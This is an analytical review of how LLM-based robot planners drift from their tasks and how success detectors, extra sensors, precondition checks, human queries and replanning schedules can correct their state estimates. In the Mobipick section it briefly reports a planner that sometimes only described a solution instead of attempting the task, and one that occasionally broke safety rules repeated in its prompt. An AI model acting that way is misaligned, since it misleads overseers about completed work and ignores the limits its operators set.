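### Whether all plan drift is an error about the state

The false entry explains the run with the can well. Explaining all plan drift the same way requires assuming that the planner chooses its actions from its state estimate, keeps the original goal, and chooses correctly when the estimate and the goal are right. If all three assumptions hold, only a wrong estimate can cause drift.

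Planners do not always act on the state they are given. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examines failures in which the model's text contained the current fact but the model acted on an outdated version. The planners that ignored Inner Monologue's object lists made a similar error. These failures count against the claim that planners act on their state estimate, if "estimate" means the written record. If it means the model's internal estimate, that could be wrong even when the record is right. But when the only evidence for the internal estimate is the action, any wrong action counts as proof of a wrong estimate, and the claim becomes true by definition.

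A system may hold more than one estimate of the state. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies systems in which one model sets sub-goals and another carries them out, in two puzzle environments. The two models often described the state differently, and the most common failures involved only this kind of mismatch. The acting model can carry out its sub-goal correctly and still go wrong because the sub-goal was meant for a different state.

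The second premise, that the planner keeps its goal, fails in the hedge-fund simulation. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to distinguish losing a goal from applying it to the wrong object, using an agent that played puzzle games. Without a stored plan, the agent abandoned its goal at nearly every step that could be scored, but it never acted on the wrong object. This is weak evidence. The score compared the agent's actions with a plan that the software had worked out but not shown to it, so a high rate of "abandonment" is unsurprising. Separate code determined which object each action affected, which largely prevented the agent from acting on the wrong one. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs.

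A planner with the right goal and the right state can still choose wrongly. On the lockbox, GPT-4o usually failed even with accurate reports. SayCan's planner sometimes stopped after bringing the first of two objects, even when its list of completed skills was accurate. The planner may have misjudged what remained to be done, but it could have worked that out from the list.

A task can also fail without plan drift. In an example from *ICLWorld*, GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a set colour order. It described the order correctly and began with the right block, but could not get the block to settle into place. After several attempts it gave up and reported the problem. Its goal, state estimate and choice of block were correct, but the robot failed at the movement.

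The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to most failures in some settings. In most of the failed trials that Song and Cai examined, the written state went wrong before the first impossible action. But their simulators supplied accurate observations and reliable actions, which left fewer other ways to fail. An impossible action is also a late sign of drift. In the run with the can, the plan left the task at line 3 with a drive to the bin, which the robot could carry out. The first impossible action, "put down the can", came at line 4.

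## Ways to check and correct the state

If a planner's record wrongly lists a step as successful, the planner can recover only if something contradicts that entry. A second check helps most when its errors are independent of those in the first report, so another look from the same bad camera angle adds little.

### Using the same images better

The simplest improvement is to change how the success detector uses the images it already has. *FailBench* tested cropping them. A vision-language model received the instruction and four frames from the attempt, but not the outcome, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. The software cropped the images from fixed cameras to this rectangle and passed them to the detector. It left images from moving cameras whole.

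With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but half of the net gain came from one collection of simulated attempts. On the other 12 collections, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma-4-31B also improved with Gemini's rectangles, from 0.768 to 0.787, but not on the simulated collection where Gemini gained most.

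Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the crop rectangle worked almost as well as cropping (0.784), while enlarging the crop to the original image size worked less well (0.774). A crop can't show a contact that the arm hides from the camera.

Each check requires one more model call. In the earlier ten-step model, with skills that work 80% of the time and errors split evenly between the two kinds, Gemini's gain would raise the share of tasks truly completed from 49% to 54%.

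The majority vote of three detectors also relied on the same images. It gained two points at about three times the cost, but scored only 0.55 on the assembly attempts, below Gemini alone. Two detectors output "failure" for almost every attempt. The other 11 all misjudged the same 59 attempts, so no majority vote among them could have judged those attempts correctly.

### Longer reasoning

The abstract of *FailBench* states that more reasoning effort does not reduce the bias towards reporting success. The only evidence is the length of Gemma's reasoning, because the researchers did not vary the effort on the same attempts.

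Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Guardian*, using the failure detector of the same name, which is also one of the 13 in FailBench. They trained three versions of one vision-language model. The first learned to give only a verdict and judged 80% of robot actions correctly. The second learned from examples with written reasoning but still gave only a verdict, and scored 81%. The third also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and scored 83%, but took 4.3 seconds per check instead of 0.68.

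Writing out the reasoning added about two points but took six times the computing time. The reasoning in the training examples averaged only 118 tokens (words or parts of words), so this result doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

The gains may be limited, though. An annotator read the reasoning for 300 of Guardian's verdicts. In 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the test set, the first mistake was in the description of the images. If the description wrongly places a sponge in the gripper, further reasoning from it is unlikely to help.

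### Guardian's effect on whole tasks

Pacaud and colleagues measured how much a checker helps a working robot, which accuracy on recordings does not show. They added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and another model controls the arm. Guardian compares the plan with an image of the scene before the robot moves, and after each action it compares images from before and after. If it reports a failure, its reasoning goes to the planner as a hint and the robot tries again, up to three times.

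Guardian raised the average success rate from 45% to 54% in simulated tests of ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. The gain was largest for sliding a block to a target, where success rose from 7% to 31%. On three tasks, success stayed at or below 20% even with Guardian, perhaps because retrying helps little if the arm keeps failing at the same movement.

A real robot arm then put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the runs, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. The table shows totals across the three tasks.

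| Checker | Normal runs completed | Runs with interference completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Guardian's base model, without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained model, verdict only | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The gain with interference, from 15% to 63%, is far too large to be chance. The gain in normal runs, from 57% to 73%, is less certain. The untrained checker helped when people interfered but seemed to do harm otherwise. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the checker being poor at telling successes from failures. False failure reports can interrupt a run that is going well, and there are more such runs when nobody interferes. The apparent harm, a drop from 34 to 28, could also be chance.

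These gains are compatible with Guardian's low mean score in *FailBench*, because the original robot system had no checker. Guardian also scored above its average on the FailBench collection recorded with the same type of arm and three cameras, so it may help less on other robots. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gains came from checking plans and how much from checking actions.

Across four test sets, Guardian classified 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones correctly. It detected 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. In a ten-step task, one plan check and ten action checks would take about 47 seconds on the high-end graphics processor that Pacaud and colleagues used.

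Extra cameras add information, since a gripper that blocks one view may not block another. Guardian's accuracy on actions was 72% with one view, 83% with several views given as separate images, and 74% with those views combined into one picture. Using several views requires more cameras and means there are more images to process.

### Asking a person when the detector is unsure

A detector could also pass its most doubtful cases to a person. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such a system, KnowLoop, in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*. After each subtask, the vision-language model LLaVA judges whether an image matches a description of the expected state.

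They compared three ways to score the model's uncertainty. The first uses the probability that the model assigns to the word it answers with. The second uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p × log p

With two possible answers, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5, and zero when one is certain. The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

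The first two scores were useful, because accuracy on 142 recorded situations rose as the most uncertain answers were removed. LLaVA's stated confidence was not useful, because it gave a usable percentage in only 46% to 69% of cases, depending on the prompt, and the percentage had little to do with whether the answer was right.

On the real robot, KnowLoop used entropy to measure uncertainty. When the entropy exceeded 0.6, the system prompted a person to judge whether the subtask had succeeded. KnowLoop's accuracy figures exclude the verdicts it referred to a person.

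| Task | Accuracy, LLaVA alone | Accuracy, KnowLoop | Checks passed to a person | Task success, LLaVA alone | Task success, KnowLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 57.6% | 78% | 28% | 30% | 70% |
| Put a phone in a drawer | 57.8% | 81.4% | 31.8% | 50% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 25.8% | 76% | 21.8% | 10% | 70% |

If the person was always right, the planner received a correct verdict in 81% to 87% of checks. Requests at these rates would interrupt someone two or three times during a ten-step errand.

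Removing uncertain verdicts cannot explain the whole gain in accuracy. In the drawer task, LLaVA alone was right in 25.8% of checks. Even if LLaVA would have been wrong on every check passed to the person, removing those checks would have raised its accuracy only to 33%, not 76%. The runs with KnowLoop must therefore have differed in some other way. A robot acting on wrong verdicts may have returned repeatedly to the same confusing situation, which would have lowered LLaVA's score when used alone. The success rates are also rough. They are all multiples of 10%, so they probably come from about ten runs per task.

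A person who looks at the scene provides largely independent evidence, but the decision to ask that person isn't independent, because it comes from the same model and the same image as the verdict. If the model is confidently wrong, the person receives no question. False failure reports also waste time in KnowLoop, because the robot restarts from the first subtask after any failure verdict.

Newer detectors choose their thresholds more systematically. *FailBench* reviews several from 2025 and 2026 that look for signs of failure inside the model that controls the robot's movements. Most set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms. Engineers record the detector's scores on successful runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores, such as 5%, exceed. The limit holds only if later runs resemble the recorded ones, and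 *FailBench* notes that such detectors become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. These detectors are meant to stop or retry a run in progress, so they don't provide a newer measure of how accuracy varies with the number of requests to a person.

### Sound, force and touch

A sensor of a different kind is less likely to repeat the camera's mistake. As an invented example, suppose a force sensor in the gripper detects an object after 95% of good grasps and 10% of failed ones, and errs independently of the camera. After the camera-based success report in the sponge example, a positive reading would raise the probability of a good grasp from 0.91 to 0.99. A negative reading would lower it to 0.37, which would be a good reason to check the gripper before driving off.

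REFLECT, a system that Liu, Bahety and Song presented in 2023, uses sound as well as images. Sound can reveal an event outside the camera's view, such as a can hitting the floor. The system turns the robot's sensor data into a written summary, which a language model uses to explain what went wrong and propose a correction. Zheng and colleagues point out that REFLECT depends on failure detectors designed by hand, which makes it harder to reuse for other tasks.

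The 30 staged kitchen failures in *FailBench* come from REFLECT. *FailBench* leaves measuring how much the force and sound recordings in some of its collections would help to future work. Running the same detector on the assembly recordings with and without the force data would test this directly.

The closest measurement so far of how much a different kind of sensor helps comes from Bedi's simulated peg task, where the original check used only joint readings. A second detector that also used joint readings caught 65% of the remaining false successes, while one that used the camera image caught 94%.

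Force sensors and microphones add hardware, and engineers have to learn what their signals mean for each skill. The state can still be wrong with these sensors in place. A force reading can show that the gripper is holding something but may not show whether it is a cola or a lemonade. A microphone may not pick up a sponge dropped on a towel, because the drop makes little noise.

### Checking preconditions before a skill runs

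Before the robot runs a skill, software can check whether the skill's preconditions hold. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used failed checks to repair plans. Engineers define each skill's preconditions, and a program compares them with a state stored outside the language model. If a precondition is not met, the model receives an error message and proposes a corrective step.

In one example, a robot preparing for a run is sitting when the planner chooses "walk to shoes". The error message shows that the robot is sitting, so the model adds "stand up". Later the planner chooses to pick up a drink while the gripper is holding a cap. The model proposes putting the cap on the door, but a second check finds that the robot is not near the door, so the model adds a step to walk there first. The most detailed error messages give the skill, the object and the unmet precondition, while the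 simplest indicate only that the task failed.

In VirtualHome, a simulated household, human judges rated 49.63% of CAPE's plans as correct, compared with 28.89% for a version of SayCan. Both methods used the simulator's true state, which SayCan used for its feasibility scores, so CAPE probably did better because its model received the reason for a failure. The judges read the plans as text, so their ratings do not measure how well a robot carried them out.

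A precondition check is only as reliable as the state it uses. In the example of the missed can, the planner has just chosen "put down the can". If the program reads "pick up the can: success" from the record, the check passes because it relies on the same error as the planner. If the program instead reads a sensor in the gripper, which may be unaffected by that error, the check fails and the planner is told that the can is missing.

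These checks run quickly, but somebody has to write the preconditions for every skill, and each repair requires another call to the language model. The checks can't detect a skill that fails even though its preconditions hold, or a side effect such as the contaminated cutting board in *SIMMER*.

### Mobipick's semantic state

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 plans for Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera near its gripper. Before acting and from time to time afterwards, o3 requests a snapshot of the robot's semantic state. This is a list of facts, such as which table an object is on, that other software derives from stored camera observations. The planner compares the snapshot with the expected state and changes its plan if they differ.

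The snapshot comes from perception rather than from the planner's log, so it can expose an error in the log. But the software updates its facts about a table only when the arm points the camera at it, and those facts may be out of date by the time the planner reads them. The robot also cannot directly sense whether it is holding something, so the planner must track this itself. If a grasp misses but is reported as a success, a snapshot may not expose the error until the robot looks at the table again.

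A robot sometimes cannot look again before it acts. In one test, Mobipick had to carry a box with a multimeter inside to another table, and it needed to see the table's surface to put the box down safely. Pointing the camera at the table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out, so the planner had the robot inspect the table before fetching the box. The robot therefore relied on an earlier observation, and somebody could have put a cup on the table in the meantime.

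In a longer test, Mobipick gathered all the objects on one table. It put the box down without looking at the surface again, which worked only because there was still plenty of room. At the end it went back to an earlier table to confirm that nothing was left. The planner checked for outside events irregularly, sometimes several times in a row, despite repeated changes to its instructions. If a system needs regular checks, it would be better to have ordinary software trigger them.

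Lima and colleagues also added a second language model that reads the log and decides whether the planner has made a real attempt at the task. It can detect when the planner has only described a solution. But it has no sensors or tools of its own, so a false report of success in the log misleads it too.

The demonstrations come without error rates or timings. Lima and colleagues say each call to the remote model adds delay and costs money. They also report having to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt because the planner still occasionally broke them.

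### How often to replan

New observations help only if the planner uses them. *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025; not the CogWAM group) tested how many actions a robot should execute before it replans, which control engineers call the control horizon. The planner had to move objects to the right places in an order that satisfied several rules, such as putting the red box into the basket before the grey one. The researchers tested three vision-language models in four environments, with 50 starting arrangements for each of the 12 combinations.

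In all 12 combinations, the planner put every object in place more often when it was allowed to replan once, after a failed action or at the end of the plan. The average improvement was 21.7%, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Compliance with the ordering rules did not clearly improve.

The researchers then compared three replanning schedules: every two actions, halfway through the task, and only at the end or after a failure. Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent replanning brings no meaningful benefit, which may be too strong. If the schedules were equally good, we would expect each to come first in about four combinations, so coming first in ten suggests a small but real advantage.

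However, the shortest horizon allowed up to 14 model calls for a task with 14 actions, compared with four for the middle horizon and two for the longest. Each call also adds a chance that the model will introduce a mistake into a correct plan.

### Whether to reuse the old plan

A planner can replan from the old plan or from scratch. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, giving planners that started from the old plan a note of which actions had succeeded or failed. These planners had a higher completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, with an average improvement of 28.2%, and 13 of these differences were significant. The planners that started from scratch were never significantly better.

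Reusing the old plan also preserved old mistakes. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the planner corrected fewer violations of the ordering rules when it had the old plan. With GPT-4.1-mini, coloured boxes and replanning every two actions, it made 23.5% of the possible corrections with the old plan and 76.5% without it. However, planners with the old plan usually introduced fewer new violations.

The planner without the old plan also lost the action results, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the benefit may come from knowing which action failed. A third version, with the results but without the plan, would show whether the planner could keep the benefit and still correct its mistakes.

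The planner also received the objects' positions, only the robot moved the objects, and the experiment did not include false success reports. If a report such as "pick up the can: success" were false, passing it on with the old plan would repeat the error at every replanning. A sensible precaution would be to keep the old plan as a proposal but take the current state from a new observation. This requires an extra observation each time, and that observation can also be wrong.

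### Plans that work in several possible states

If a check leaves the state in doubt, the robot can sometimes choose a plan that works either way. *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes RoVLaP, a system that does this. It maintains a belief over facts instead of a single description.

For each fact, such as "the cabinet is open", GPT-4.1 receives the camera image and a question, and the software reads the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most likely answer, the image doesn't show enough to judge the fact, and the software assigns it a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the software divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". It then multiplies the old odds by the new odds. If the old probability is 0.6 and the new one is 0.8, the updated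 odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

This rule treats each image as independent evidence, so three nearly identical images that each give 0.8 would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.98, even if all three contained the same misleading reflection. The rule as printed also has no prediction step. If the probability that the gripper holds the sponge is 0.02 before a grasp and the next image gives 0.9, the result is only 0.16, because the rule uses the old belief without first updating it for the grasp.

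Next, RoVLaP collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. A conformant planner then looks for one plan that works from every state in this set. In one example, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, and the bowl may be in a closed cabinet. The plan opens the cabinet first, which is necessary if the bowl is inside and wastes only a little time if it is not. In another, an image makes it look as if the robot is holding a book that is on a table. RoVLaP's plan includes picking up the book in case the gripper is empty.

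The robot replans when the next action might not be possible in one of the states it is considering, when new images make that set of states too unlikely, or when the plan ends and the robot is not certain enough that it has reached the goal.

The system must query the model once per fact for every image, and the plan may have to cover many states. With 20 independent facts, each 95% certain, the most likely combination has a probability of only 0.36, and it takes 187 combinations to reach a total of 0.90. Rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as the bowl being in two places, reduce this number. If no plan works for the whole set, the system lowers the threshold, which increases the risk.

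Azran and colleagues support the method with these two simulated examples. Their abstract mentions improved task success, but they do not report success rates in the main text. They also prove that the robot will eventually find a plan that works from the true state if the vision-language model is better than guessing, which by their definition requires it to favour the correct answer for every fact in every image. That condition is not met for the image in which the book seems to be in the gripper.
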